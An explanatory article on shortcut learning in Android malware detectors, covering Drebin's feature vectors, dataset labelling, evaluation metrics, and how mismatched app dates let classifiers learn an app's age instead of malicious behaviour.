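# Shortcut learning in malware detectors: when classifiers learn the date or source of a sample instead of malicious behaviour

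## What does a malware detector learn from, and what counts as a shortcut?

Malware detection is the task of deciding whether a program is harmful, ideally before anyone runs it. Antivirus companies long relied on signatures that analysts wrote by hand. Many researchers now train classifiers instead, which infer a decision rule from programs already labelled as malware (harmful) or goodware (harmless). Published scores for Android apps are often nearly perfect, but they can mislead because a classifier may use any difference between the two groups, including differences unrelated to harm. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) found that when the malware and goodware came from different years, models reached 99% accuracy but relied on signs of an app's age rather than on malicious behaviour.

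### From app package to score

An Android app is distributed as a single archive file, an APK (Android application package). Every APK includes a manifest, which the system reads to install and run the app. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests, such as SEND_SMS for sending text messages, and the hardware it needs. It also declares the app's components, through which the system starts the app's code. These are activities (screens), services, content providers (shared data) and broadcast receivers (code that reacts to system events). Components communicate through messages called intents, and the manifest lists the intents the app responds to. For example, an app that registers for BOOT_COMPLETED can start running as soon as the phone finishes booting.

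The package contains the program as bytecode, a compact instruction format that a disassembler can convert into a readable form. Some of the instructions call the API (application programming interface), the set of functions that Android offers to apps. Apps use these functions to read the phone's identifier, send a message or open a network connection, so a list of the calls shows roughly what an app can do. Examining an app this way, without running it, is called static analysis. It misses code that the app loads only at run time.

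Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built a detector from these ingredients. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, describe it as the most cited Android detector that anyone has successfully replicated. Drebin extracts eight sets of text strings from each app:

| Feature set | Found in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | android.hardware.telephony |
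| Requested permissions | manifest | SEND_SMS |
| App components | manifest | the name of a background service |
| Filtered intents | manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED |
| Restricted API calls (those that need a permission) | bytecode | sendTextMessage() |
| Used permissions (those the restricted calls need) | bytecode | SEND_SMS |
| Suspicious API calls | bytecode | getDeviceId() |
| Network addresses | bytecode | lebar.gicp.net |

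Drebin pools the strings from all eight sets into one list, which had about 545,000 entries in the original study. It represents an app as a vector with one position per entry, set to 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. Nearly all positions are 0 for any given app. The vector does not record order, frequency or context, so a call has the same effect on it whether the call appears in an advertising library or in code that steals data.

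A linear support vector machine (SVM) does the learning. Geometrically, it fits the flat boundary that separates the malware vectors from the goodware vectors with the widest margin. The result is one number per string, a weight w_s, and the score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

f(x) = Σ w_s, over all strings s in x

Drebin reports malware when an app's score f(x) exceeds a threshold. Strings with positive weights raise the score, and strings with negative weights lower it. Every verdict therefore breaks down into contributions from single strings, so one can read a weight as evidence for or against malice.

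The strings that contribute most to a detection often match what the malware does. FakeInstaller is a malware family, a group of closely related samples, that sends expensive text messages from repackaged copies of popular apps. The largest contributions to its detection came from the call sendSMS (1.12) and the permission SEND_SMS (0.84). For DroidKungFu, which tries to gain full control of the phone, the string system/bin/su contributed 1.30, and su is the command that grants such control. But the largest contribution for DroidKungFu, 2.02, came from SIG_STR, an intent that many samples of the family use to trigger their background service. Responding to an intent is not harmful in itself. A weight reflects how well a string helped separate the two classes in the training data, which can happen for reasons other than harm.

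Daoudi and colleagues re-ran Drebin on four datasets and found that in each, at least 88.9% of the features were component names and network addresses, which developers choose freely and can change without changing what the app does. A subset of features roughly a thousand times smaller performed about as well as the full set. They also concluded that Drebin's explanations do not reflect how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The weights of an app's features still add up to its score, but when many strings carry the same information, training can divide the weight among them in more than one way, so a small weight does not prove that the underlying cue is unimportant.

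The representation is still in use. For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025 and gave each a Drebin-style vector, along with features from running the app and from its function-call graph. They kept only strings that vary appreciably between apps, which cut the vector from 501,525 positions to 2,390.

### Where the samples and labels come from

Most recent Android studies draw on AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg collection that currently holds 27,429,858 APKs. Many are successive versions of the same app. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *AndroZoo*, counted 8.7 million distinct apps at the end of 2023, with an average of 2.74 versions each. The APKs come from Google Play, Android's official store; Chinese stores such as Anzhi and AppChina; and other sources, including VirusShare, a repository of malware samples. According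 to AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs*, each entry gives the markets where the collectors saw the APK, but the app may also have appeared in others.

Earlier datasets drew on equally mixed sources. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues started with 96,150 apps from Google Play, 19,545 from Chinese markets, 2,810 from Russian ones and 13,106 from Android websites, malware forums and security blogs, and added an existing malware collection.

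Researchers can't inspect so many apps by hand, so they take their labels from VirusTotal, an online service that runs dozens of antivirus engines on a file and returns their verdicts. Because the engines disagree, a study has to set a VirusTotal threshold, the number of engines that must flag an app before it counts as malware. Drebin used a threshold of two out of ten chosen scanners. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) required four detections, treated only apps with none as goodware, and excluded the apps in between, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo at the time. Kamol and colleagues follow the same rule, while Daoudi and colleagues required six detections.

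A higher threshold yields cleaner malware labels, but it leaves out doubtful apps, which are probably the hardest to classify and which a detector in real use cannot skip. For this reason, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that researchers must not remove apps with uncertain labels from the test data. They also found that the threshold changes which stores the malware comes from. An app drawn at random from AndroZoo comes from Google Play about 80% of the time, but with a threshold of ten detections, it comes from a Chinese market 70% of the time.

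### How researchers score a detector

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues reported that Drebin detects 94% of malware while raising a false alarm on 1% of goodware. Pendlebury and colleagues take 10% as a realistic share of malware among Android apps, with published estimates running from 6% to 18.8%. Put together, these figures give the following counts for 1,000 apps:

| | Detector reports malware | Detector reports goodware |
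|---|---|---|
| 100 malware apps | 94 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) |
| 900 goodware apps | 9 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, (94 + 891) / 1,000, or 98.5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 94 / 103, or 91%. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches, 94 / 100, or 94%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.93 here, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.

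Accuracy is a poor guide when malware is rare. A detector that labelled every app goodware would be 90% accurate on these 1,000 apps but have a recall of zero. Precision depends heavily on the proportion of apps that are malware. If only 100 apps in 10,000 were malware, the original detector would raise 99 false alarms alongside its 94 correct ones. Its precision would fall to 49%, while its accuracy would rise slightly, to 99%.

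### When a pattern is a shortcut

None of these scores depends on why a verdict was correct. Arp, Quiring and colleagues list ten common pitfalls of machine learning in security. One is spurious correlations, where "artifacts unrelated to the security problem create shortcut patterns for separating classes" and the model adapts to the artifacts instead of solving the actual task. Their example is a network attack detector whose training data contain many attacks from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognise that region's addresses instead of general features of attacks.

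The same thing can happen with an app's vector. Suppose Android gained an API method in 2016, and all the malware in a dataset is older than that. The string for the method then appears in some goodware and no malware, so the SVM will probably give it a negative weight. Pendlebury and colleagues name new API methods as a spurious feature of this sort. If the test apps come from the same collection, they have the same gap in dates, and the weight improves the test score as an informative weight on SEND_SMS would. The detector fails later, on malware that uses the new method.

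A pattern can be a valid signal in one setting and a shortcut in another, depending on the purpose of the system. Arp, Quiring and colleagues make this point and advise researchers to state the objective in advance and check what the model has learned against it. For a malware detector, they say, the features should relate to malicious activity. By that standard, relying on a store's name or a new API method is a shortcut, but relying on an app's use of an old API version may not always be.

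*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study by Pendlebury and colleagues, also applies the idea to features specific to the malware families prevalent when the training data were gathered. This seems too broad. For example, the address lebar.gicp.net, which contributed 0.93 to the detection of the GoldDream family, belongs to the server to which that malware sends stolen data. The address is about as direct a sign of malice as static analysis can offer, even though it will go out of date.

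### Three problems with time

Temporal inconsistency means that the goodware and malware in a dataset come from different periods. A typical case combines malware from 2010 with goodware from 2020. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most malware datasets are not updated after release, while recent goodware is easy to get from Google Play. Because the two classes differ in age, a detector can use an app's age as a shortcut to tell them apart.

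Temporal leakage occurs when the split between training and test data lets a detector train on samples newer than some of those it must classify in the test, which could never happen in real use. The original evaluation of Drebin is an example. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues randomly chose two thirds of their apps, which dated from August 2010 to October 2012, for training and used the rest for testing, so an app from 2012 could help to classify one from 2010. Another of their experiments suggests how much this may matter. Drebin had difficulty detecting a malware family when they withheld it from training, and putting back just ten samples per family raised average detection by more than 25 percent. A random split supplies such samples for most families, including some not yet discovered when the older test apps appeared. Temporal leakage can occur even if the dates of goodware and malware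 match perfectly.

Concept drift is a change in the world rather than a mistake in the dataset. Goodware and malware both evolve, so a detector that was sound when trained gets worse. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, with both classes drawn from the same years. One based on decision trees reached an F1 of 0.97 on held-out apps from those two years, but averaged 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with large swings from year to year. The decline came mostly from new malware that the detector took for goodware. The share of malware it missed rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

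Pendlebury and colleagues proposed sampling rules to prevent inconsistency and leakage, and compared the effects of both problems on Drebin, with malware making up 10% of the data. F1 was 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation that ignored dates, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth in rotation. It was 0.77 when goodware and malware came from different periods, and 0.58 when both classes came from the same periods and every training app was older than every test app. The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 does not measure leakage alone, because a split by date also exposes the detector to drift.

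Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger dataset covering five years, where the mismatched periods gave an F1 of 0.30, below the 0.47 of the realistic setting. A plausible explanation is that the shortcut raises the score only if the test data repeat the mismatch in the training data. For example, if the training malware dates from 2012 and the training goodware from 2014, an API method that Android introduced in 2013 can appear only in the goodware. A detector that learns to treat this method as a sign of goodware can then miss test malware from 2015 that uses it.

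## How do an app's features reveal when it was built?

An app's feature vector contains several clues to its age, including new API methods. Google releases a new version of Android roughly every year. Each version adds calls, permissions and components, and discourages the use of some older ones. An era feature is one whose presence depends on when the app was built.

### API levels and SDK versions

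Each version of Android's programming interface has a number, called the API level. Android 4.4 (2013) has level 19, Android 8.0 (2017) has level 26, and Android 16 has level 36. Developers use these numbers in an app's manifest to declare which versions of Android the app is compatible with, according to Google's reference page *&lt;uses-sdk&gt;*. The minimum SDK (software development kit) version is the lowest level on which the app will run. The target SDK version is the level the developer says they built and tested the app for.

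The target version also affects how an app runs. Where feasible, a change in Android's behaviour applies only to apps that target the release that introduced it or a later one, according to Google's *Android SDK version properties*.

An app can use calls newer than its minimum version and still run on old phones if the code first checks the phone's API level, as Google advises. An app that runs on level 16 can therefore contain a call from level 21, and that call rules out a build date before 2014.

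New Android releases add far more to the API than they remove. Google's *API Change Statistics* list 1,750 additions and 8 removals between API levels 36 and 37, and Google counted 1,301 additions and 87 removals between levels 34 and 35. A single release can also add or remove whole packages. Google's *Android API Differences Report* for level 28 lists android.hardware.biometrics as added and android.test as removed.

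Google rarely removes calls. It usually deprecates them instead, advising developers to stop using them but leaving them in place. Liu and colleagues count deprecated features as removed because developers who follow the official advice will stop using them. But an added call gives a firm earliest date for an app, while a deprecated call only makes an early date more likely, since developers may keep old code for years.

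### Google Play's rule on target versions

Google Play requires new phone apps and updates to target a recent version of Android. Since 31 August 2026, they have had to target API level 36 or higher, according to Google, up from level 35 a year earlier. Developers could ask for an extension to 1 November 2026. An existing app that targets level 34 or lower stays available to people who have already installed it, but new users can find it only if their phone's Android version is no newer than the app's target. The rule exempts private apps that an organisation distributes internally and sets lower levels for watches, televisions and cars.

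An app's target version roughly indicates when it was submitted to Google Play. A developer who submitted a phone app with target version 35 must have done so between 2024, when that version came out, and the end of August 2026, or the end of October with an extension. Google Play's rule doesn't apply to apps distributed elsewhere, so their developers can keep an old target version, and malware authors may have their own reasons for doing so.

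Drebin's eight feature sets do not include the target version, but raising it changes strings that they do include. The migration guide from Google lists what developers have to change at each step, for example:

| New target | Purpose | Permission the app must now request |
|---|---|---|
| API level 28 (Android 9) | Running a foreground service, a task that continues while the user does something else | FOREGROUND_SERVICE |
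| API level 29 (Android 10) | Reading the user's step count | ACTIVITY_RECOGNITION |
| API level 29 (Android 10) | Reading the location while in the background | ACCESS_BACKGROUND_LOCATION |
| API level 31 (Android 12) | Using Bluetooth | BLUETOOTH_SCAN, BLUETOOTH_ADVERTISE or BLUETOOTH_CONNECT, in place of BLUETOOTH and BLUETOOTH_ADMIN |

A step counter that targets API level 28 and one that targets level 29 can do exactly the same thing, but only the newer one has to request the ACTIVITY_RECOGNITION permission, because Android's rules changed.

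### Libraries and build tools

Much of an app's code comes from libraries, which developers add to show advertisements, receive push messages or support older phones. The build tools merge a library's components and permissions into the app's manifest, where they look no different from the developer's own.

Libraries have version histories too. In its migration guide, Google tells developers to move from Google Cloud Messaging, its older service for push messages, to Firebase Cloud Messaging. Google also recommends there that an app's target version not exceed the major version of its Support Library, a library that makes newer Android functions available on older phones. The two numbers therefore tend to rise together. A single function can also exist in several forms introduced at different times. For example, Google offers a getImei() call in Android itself and another in a support library,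 which added it in version 1.6.0.

An app's packaging also changes with the API level it targets. Apps that target level 30 need a newer type of digital signature, APK Signature Scheme v2, and can no longer compress the file that indexes their resources. Drebin's features include neither detail, but a detector that reads the raw bytes of the package could detect them.

*Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly Drebin's strings change. It compared the strings in 75,000 apps dated 2017 to 2019 with those in 6,250 apps from the first three months of 2020. Of the activity names in the later apps, 60% did not appear in the earlier ones. The share was 34% for network addresses, 33% for requested permissions (which include permissions that developers define themselves) and zero for API calls.

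That figure is zero despite more than a thousand additions per release, probably because Drebin searches for a limited set of calls (the study counted 307 restricted and 25 suspicious ones), so most new calls never enter the feature vector. The calls in the set can still become more or less common, which a count of new strings does not measure. The 60% for activities probably overstates how much their names reveal about an app's age, because a classifier learns nothing about other apps from a name that occurs in only one. A name can indicate an app's era only if it occurs in many apps, as the names of library components do.

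### Three dated features

The call getDeviceId() returns a phone's unique identifier, such as its IMEI, the serial number of a GSM phone. It has existed since API level 1. Google deprecated it in level 26 and introduced two replacements in the same release, getImei() for GSM phones and getMeid() for phones on the rival CDMA standard. Yu (2017) explained in *Deprecated getDeviceId and added getMeid and getImei*, the note accompanying the change in Android's source code, that getDeviceId() could not return a constant identifier when the phone type changed. Google deprecated getMeid() in level 36 because Android no longer supports CDMA.

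Google also restricted which apps may read the identifier. Before Android 10, an app needed the permission READ_PHONE_STATE, which users could grant. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device identifiers*, apps now need READ_PRIVILEGED_PHONE_STATE, which is available only to system apps. With a few exceptions, such as the phone's default text-message app, an ordinary app that targets level 29 or higher now gets an error when it calls getDeviceId(). Goodware from 2011 therefore had a reason to make the call that most recent goodware lacks. Drebin lists the call as suspicious because it gives access to sensitive data, so the same string gives some evidence of both an app's behaviour and its age.

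GET_TASKS is a permission that allows an app to get information about current or recently running tasks, according to a comment in the e Foundation's copy of Android's source code. Google's *Manifest.permission* lists it as deprecated in API level 21 (Android 5.0) and "no longer enforced". In the same release, Google deprecated getRecentTasks(), which listed recent tasks, to improve users' privacy. According to Google's *Android 5.0 Behavior Changes*, the call still returns the app's own tasks and possibly a few harmless ones, such as the home screen. Google recommends getAppTasks() for developers who need only their app's own tasks. A recent app that still requests GET_TASKS probably does so because of leftover code or to support very old phones.

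The Google Mobile Ads activity is an app component that displays advertisements. Liu and colleagues, who list it as gms.ads.adactivity, date it to October 2013, when Google made its advertising API part of Google Play services. They associate it with Android 4.4 and API level 19, but it belongs to a library that developers add to their apps, so Android's own lists of API changes would not include it. Apps from 2011 could also show advertisements, but not through an activity with this name.

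### How three calls can produce a near-perfect score

A small calculation shows how much a few era features can affect a detector. Suppose Android gained a call in 2016 that occurs in 70% of apps from 2019 and none from 2011. These shares are the same for malware and goodware, so the call has no connection with harm. Suppose also that a detector receives equal numbers of malware and goodware, and labels an app malware if it lacks the call.

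If all the apps date from 2019, the rule correctly labels 30% of the malware and 70% of the goodware, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Its accuracy is also 50% if they all date from 2011, because it then labels every app malware. But if the malware dates from 2011 and the goodware from 2019, the rule correctly labels all of the malware and 70% of the goodware, and its accuracy is 85%.

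Suppose a rule uses three such calls and labels an app malware only if it lacks all of them. Assume also that, among apps from the same year, containing one of the calls does not change the probability of containing another. Then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%, of 2019 apps lack all three. The rule mislabels only that share of the goodware, and its accuracy rises to 98.65%. If the goodware and malware swap dates, the same rule labels all the goodware malware and catches only 2.7% of the malware.

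| Rule | Malware from | Goodware from | Correct on malware | Correct on goodware | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call absent | 2019 | 2019 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| One call absent | 2011 | 2019 | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| All three absent | 2011 | 2019 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.65% |
| All three absent | 2019 | 2011 | 2.7% | 0% | 1.35% |

In general, if k independent calls each occur in a share p of the newer apps, the rule's accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)^k / 2 on the original data and (1 − p)^k / 2 on the swapped data. These add up to 1, so any increase in accuracy on the original data lowers accuracy on the swapped data by the same amount.

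A linear SVM can express this rule exactly. If each of the three calls has a weight of −1 and every other string has a weight of 0, an app with none of the calls scores 0 and every other app scores −1 or less. A threshold of −0.5 separates the two groups.

Real calls are rarely independent, since a single library can add several at once. If the three calls always occurred together, the second and third would add nothing and the accuracy would stay at 85%. If they only tended to occur together, the accuracy would be between 85% and 98.65%. But a real vector has far more than three era features, and they need not be common. With 35 independent calls that each occur in only 10% of the newer apps, the accuracy would be 98.7%.

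### Why deleting the dated features is not enough

Android's documentation records when Google added or deprecated platform features, so it can be used to identify dated ones, such as getDeviceId() and GET_TASKS, and delete them from the vector. This would miss the Mobile Ads activity and everything else that comes from libraries.

Features that Google neither added nor deprecated during the period a dataset covers can still reveal an app's age if they became more or less common. Apps that target API level 31 must request ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION, for approximate location, whenever they request ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION, for precise location. The coarse permission is much older than this rule, but the rule gives developers a new reason to request it. READ_PHONE_STATE has probably become less common, since it no longer gives ordinary apps access to the phone's identifier. Deleting getDeviceId() from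 the feature vector but keeping this permission would therefore preserve some of the same information about age.

Malware also changes over time. *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem* (2018) covers more than 1.2 million malware samples from 2010 to 2017, focusing on malicious code that attackers insert into copies of legitimate apps. In 2010 it was very common for malware to make money by sending premium-rate text messages, but by the end of the period only a minority of families did so. Over 90% of the malicious code active in 2017 used advanced obfuscation, which hides what a program does from static analysis. The SEND_SMS permission is therefore more typical of early malware than of late malware. Sending such messages is the harm itself, so the permission isn't a shortcut, but a detector that relies on it will do best on malware from the early years.

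Many small shifts in feature frequency are together enough to recover an app's date. Suppose a feature occurs in 60% of apps from 2011 and 40% of apps from 2019, regardless of class. With malware from 2011 and goodware from 2019, the rule "present means malware" is only 60% accurate. But a majority vote of 25 such independent features is about 85% accurate, and a vote of 101 is about 98% accurate. If the malware is instead from 2019 and the goodware from 2011, the same vote of 101 is only about 2% accurate. A list of API changes would include none of these features, because none is new or deprecated. Related features would add less than independent ones, but even the reduced vector that Kamol and colleagues used for *McNdroid* has 2,390 positions.

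Deleting more features can make a detector miss more malware. Minnei and colleagues retrained Drebin without the names of activities, services, receivers and providers, the groups with the highest share of new strings, and tested it on nine successive quarters from April 2020 to June 2022. Precision stayed about the same, but recall and F1 were lower than with the full feature set in every quarter. The test data contained malware and goodware from the same periods, so a mismatch in dates is unlikely to explain why the names helped. The researchers' explanation is that malware authors make small changes to existing samples and reuse their components, so a familiar component name helps to identify a new variant.

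## How common are mismatched collections in published work?

At least six published studies of Android malware detection combined older malware with newer goodware, according to Liu and colleagues. The real number is probably much higher, because several of the most popular malware collections contain nothing from after 2013, and some include no goodware. The surveys so far do not provide a reliable percentage, since most studies do not report the dates of their apps.

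### Why malware is usually the older class

Building a malware collection takes far more work than downloading goodware, so researchers tend to release a collection once and leave it unchanged. The Android Malware Genome Project, or Malgenome, released 1,260 samples from 2010 and 2011, with a manual analysis of each. Researchers building later collections relied on antivirus engines but often set strict conditions. *Dataset Bias in Android Malware Detection* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that AMD (the Android Malware Dataset) counted an app as malware only if at least 28 engines flagged it. For RmvDroid, Google also had to have removed the app from Google Play.

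Conditions like these delay the inclusion of new malware, because engines need time to recognise it and Google needs time to remove it. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, cite earlier research in which the engines' verdicts became more stable after about a year. A malware collection is therefore somewhat out of date when it is released, and becomes more so over time.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) lists six collections that contain only malware, including Malgenome and AMD, and VirusShare supplies no goodware either. Researchers who use these have to find goodware elsewhere. The easiest source is Google Play, which offers the current version of each app. Someone who collected goodware for Malgenome this way in 2019 would have compared malware from 2010 and 2011 with apps that were mostly several years newer. Researchers can avoid this mismatch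 by using AndroZoo, which also keeps older apps, but only if they select apps by date.

Adding more malware collections doesn't necessarily help, because they overlap. AMD includes samples up to 2016, but Lin and colleagues note that it shares many samples with Malgenome and Drebin. KronoDroid reuses malware from Drebin and AMD.

Very recent malware is also scarce. When Tegegn and Rubin gathered apps in 2025, they found fewer than 100 malware apps in AndroZoo for each year from 2024 onwards after removing duplicates, so they ended their dataset at 2023. A researcher who downloads this year's goodware may not find enough malware to match it.

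### How many detectors use the old collections

Tegegn and Rubin searched 71 leading journals and conferences in early 2025. Of the 1,446 papers they found, they kept the 158 that proposed an original machine-learning detector for Android malware in general, and recorded where each study got its malware. Some studies used several sources, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Source of malware | Malware samples | Years | Share of the 158 detectors |
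|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 5,560 | 2010–2012 | 37% |
| AndroZoo | depends on the study | depends on the study | 32% |
| VirusShare | depends on the study | depends on the study | 32% |
| Malgenome | 1,260 | 2010–2011 | 22% |
| AMD | 24,553 | 2010–2016 | 16% |
| Contagio | about 1,200 | 2011–2013 | 10% |

Of the 158 detectors, 111 appeared in 2020 or later and 47 before that. Drebin's 37% share amounts to about 58 detectors. Even if all 47 earlier detectors used Drebin's malware, at least 11 of the newer ones must have used it too, when it was more than seven years old.

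Using old malware does not by itself create a mismatch. Drebin's original dataset also included 123,453 goodware apps from the same period, so a study that used both classes would have had matching dates. Malgenome contains no goodware, so the 22% of studies that used it, about 35 detectors, had to get goodware elsewhere, although some may have chosen apps from the same years as the malware.

### Six studies with mismatched dates

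Liu and colleagues looked for mismatches among 132 studies they had reviewed earlier, most of which gave no dates for their samples. They identified six mismatched studies, all of which used older malware and newer goodware and reported high scores.

One of them is the work of Karbab, Debbabi and colleagues (2017), who proposed MalDozer in *Android Malware Detection using Deep Learning on API Method Sequences*. MalDozer is a neural network that reads an app's API calls in order. Su, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *DroidDeep*, used another type of neural network, and Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, tested methods for explaining a detector's verdicts. The remaining three are DeepRefiner, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), an earlier detector by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2016), and an analysis of deep learning by Khoda, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2019). Liu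 and colleagues give these years and scores:

| Study | Malware from | Goodware from | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalDozer | 2011–2017 | 2017 | F1 0.96 |
| DeepRefiner | before 2015 | 2016 | accuracy 97.7% |
| Su, Zhang and colleagues | 2011–2016 | 2016 | accuracy 99.5%, F1 0.975 |
| Khoda and colleagues | 2010–2016 | 2019 | accuracy 98.7%, F1 0.985 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2010–2017 | 2019–2020 | precision 99.6%, F1 0.977 |
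| DroidDeep | 2011–2017 | 2020 | accuracy 99.5% |

Some of these years are doubtful. DroidDeep came out on 3 January 2020, so its goodware can hardly date from 2020. Fan and colleagues give no collection date for their goodware, which is 10,000 apps from Google Play, and their malware runs to 2018 rather than 2017. Liu and colleagues may have inferred some of the goodware years from publication dates. A download date is also only an upper limit, since an app downloaded in 2016 might have last been updated in 2013. The malware is probably older on average in all six studies, but the gaps could be smaller than the table suggests.

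A single row of the table can also cover several gaps. Fan and colleagues combined the same 10,000 goodware apps with each of five malware collections, from Malgenome to RmvDroid, whose samples date from 2014 to 2018. Karbab and colleagues tested MalDozer on Malgenome, on Drebin, on their own malware and on a merged set, with about 38,000 goodware apps from Google Play. MalDozer's F1 score ranged from 0.96 to 0.99, and the table shows only the lowest. The gap would be about six years for Malgenome, but there may be none for the newest malware in the merged set.

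Most of the other 126 studies can't be checked, so six out of 132 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Liu and colleagues also report that 29 of 30 studies from 2014 to 2020, which they took from another group's survey, lacked a realistic experimental design. This criticism covers more than mismatched dates, since an experiment can also be unrealistic because half of its apps are malware, for example, or because of temporal leakage. The 29 studies therefore cannot all count as cases of temporal inconsistency.

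### Surveys of datasets and methods

Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 computer security papers published over ten years at four leading security conferences. Only six of the papers were about malware detection. Two researchers checked each paper for the ten pitfalls, then discussed it with a third who could settle disputes. They found sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem well, in 60% of the papers, and at least a partial form of it in 90%. They found spurious correlations in six papers (20%).

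The 20% is probably too low for these 30 papers. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, and they counted a pitfall as absent if a paper had narrowed its claims to allow for it. They also had particular trouble judging spurious correlations, because many studies made no attempt to explain their models' decisions. Of the 49 researchers with papers in the review who answered a questionnaire, 69% agreed that sampling bias is frequent in security research. But sampling bias covers much more than dates, and six papers on malware are too few to estimate a rate for Android detectors.

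Chow and colleagues surveyed datasets rather than detectors. They started with papers that cite Malgenome or Drebin, added the top 100 Google Scholar results for Android malware detection, and then followed citations of every dataset they found. They searched 527 papers and found 42 datasets. Because the search began with papers citing two old malware collections, it may have favoured studies that build on those collections.

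In 33 of the 42 datasets, samples were chosen without regard to the type of timestamp. An app can have several dates, such as when its developer built it, when a store published it and when VirusTotal first received it. These dates can be far apart because old malware keeps circulating. If a dataset uses one type of date for goodware and another for malware, goodware and malware listed under the same year can therefore come from different periods.

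More than half of the datasets mixed apps from several sources. This does not bias a comparison of goodware and malware if both have the same mix, but in some datasets they do not. In APIGraph, for example, both classes cover the same years, 2012 to 2018, by design. Nearly all of its goodware appeared on Google Play, but only 10% of its malware did, and 82% of the malware was in VirusShare. A detector might therefore learn the difference in source, even though the dates match.

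Only two of the 42 datasets, TESSERACT and Transcendent, met at least three of the survey's five recommendations. This is weak evidence of how common mismatched dates are, because the recommendations also cover dataset size and include a VirusTotal threshold of exactly two. Both datasets share two authors with the survey, Fabio Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro, so it is not surprising that they came closest to its standards.

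### From mismatched data to a shortcut

If a study reports no dates, readers cannot tell whether its classes come from the same period. Chow and colleagues give no years for about a quarter of the 42 datasets, including MalDozer's, for which Liu and colleagues do give years. So whether a study counts as mismatched can depend on how a reviewer fills in missing dates.

Even a confirmed mismatch shows only that a shortcut was available to the detector. Many detectors could probably have used one, since Tegegn and Rubin found that 52% use API calls as features and 46% use permissions, both of which can reveal an app's age. MalDozer was especially exposed because it does not filter the calls, yet Karbab and colleagues report that it is resilient to changes in the API over time. The sample dates do not show how much of MalDozer's score came from recognising an app's age.

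Inspecting the features behind a verdict does not always show whether a detector relies on an app's age. Fan and colleagues applied five explanation methods to one detector's classification of an app as malware. One method, LIME, ranked getDeviceId() among the five most important features, but that call can indicate an app's age as well as its behaviour. The methods also gave conflicting results. The permission READ_SMS made the malware verdict more likely according to LIME but less likely according to SHAP, another of the five. A more direct check is to change the years of the goodware and malware and test the detector again.

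## What happens when goodware and malware come from different years?

Liu and colleagues ran this check on Drebin. They trained it on malware from 2010 to 2012 and goodware from 2018 to 2020, and it correctly classified 99.3% of apps from the same collection. When the dates were swapped, with malware from 2018 to 2020 and goodware from 2010 to 2012, its accuracy fell to 14.2%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

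They present their study as the first on temporal inconsistency, but Pendlebury and colleagues had compared matched and mismatched periods four years earlier. What was new in the later study was that it examined which features the detectors relied on and swapped the years of the goodware and malware.

### Five combinations of years

The dataset consisted of 165,000 apps from AndroZoo: 132,000 goodware and 33,000 malware, with 3,000 malware apps for each year from 2010 to 2020. Liu and colleagues tested three approaches that offer some explanation of their verdicts, including Drebin and XMal. XMal, which Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a neural network that uses only 154 features (94 API calls and 60 permissions). Its attention layer assigns each feature a positive weight, and these weights serve as the explanation.

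In the remaining approach, Fan and colleagues trained several standard classifiers and explained their predictions with methods such as LIME, which approximates a classifier's behaviour around a single app with a weighted sum that is easier to interpret. Fan and colleagues had not published their full list of features, so Liu and colleagues used XMal's 154 features for these classifiers.

Every setting had equal numbers of malware and goodware, and all the scores come from ten-fold cross-validation. One setting drew on all eleven years, with 33,000 apps per class. The other four had 9,000 apps per class, and each class was either old (2010 to 2012) or new (2018 to 2020). Drebin scored as follows:

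| Malware from | Goodware from | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 0.924 |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 0.926 |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 0.954 |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.991 |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0.993 |

The increase from 95% to 99% eliminated most of the errors. Among 18,000 apps, Drebin misclassified about 1,330 when both classes were new, about 840 when both were old, and only 130 to 160 when the two classes came from different years.

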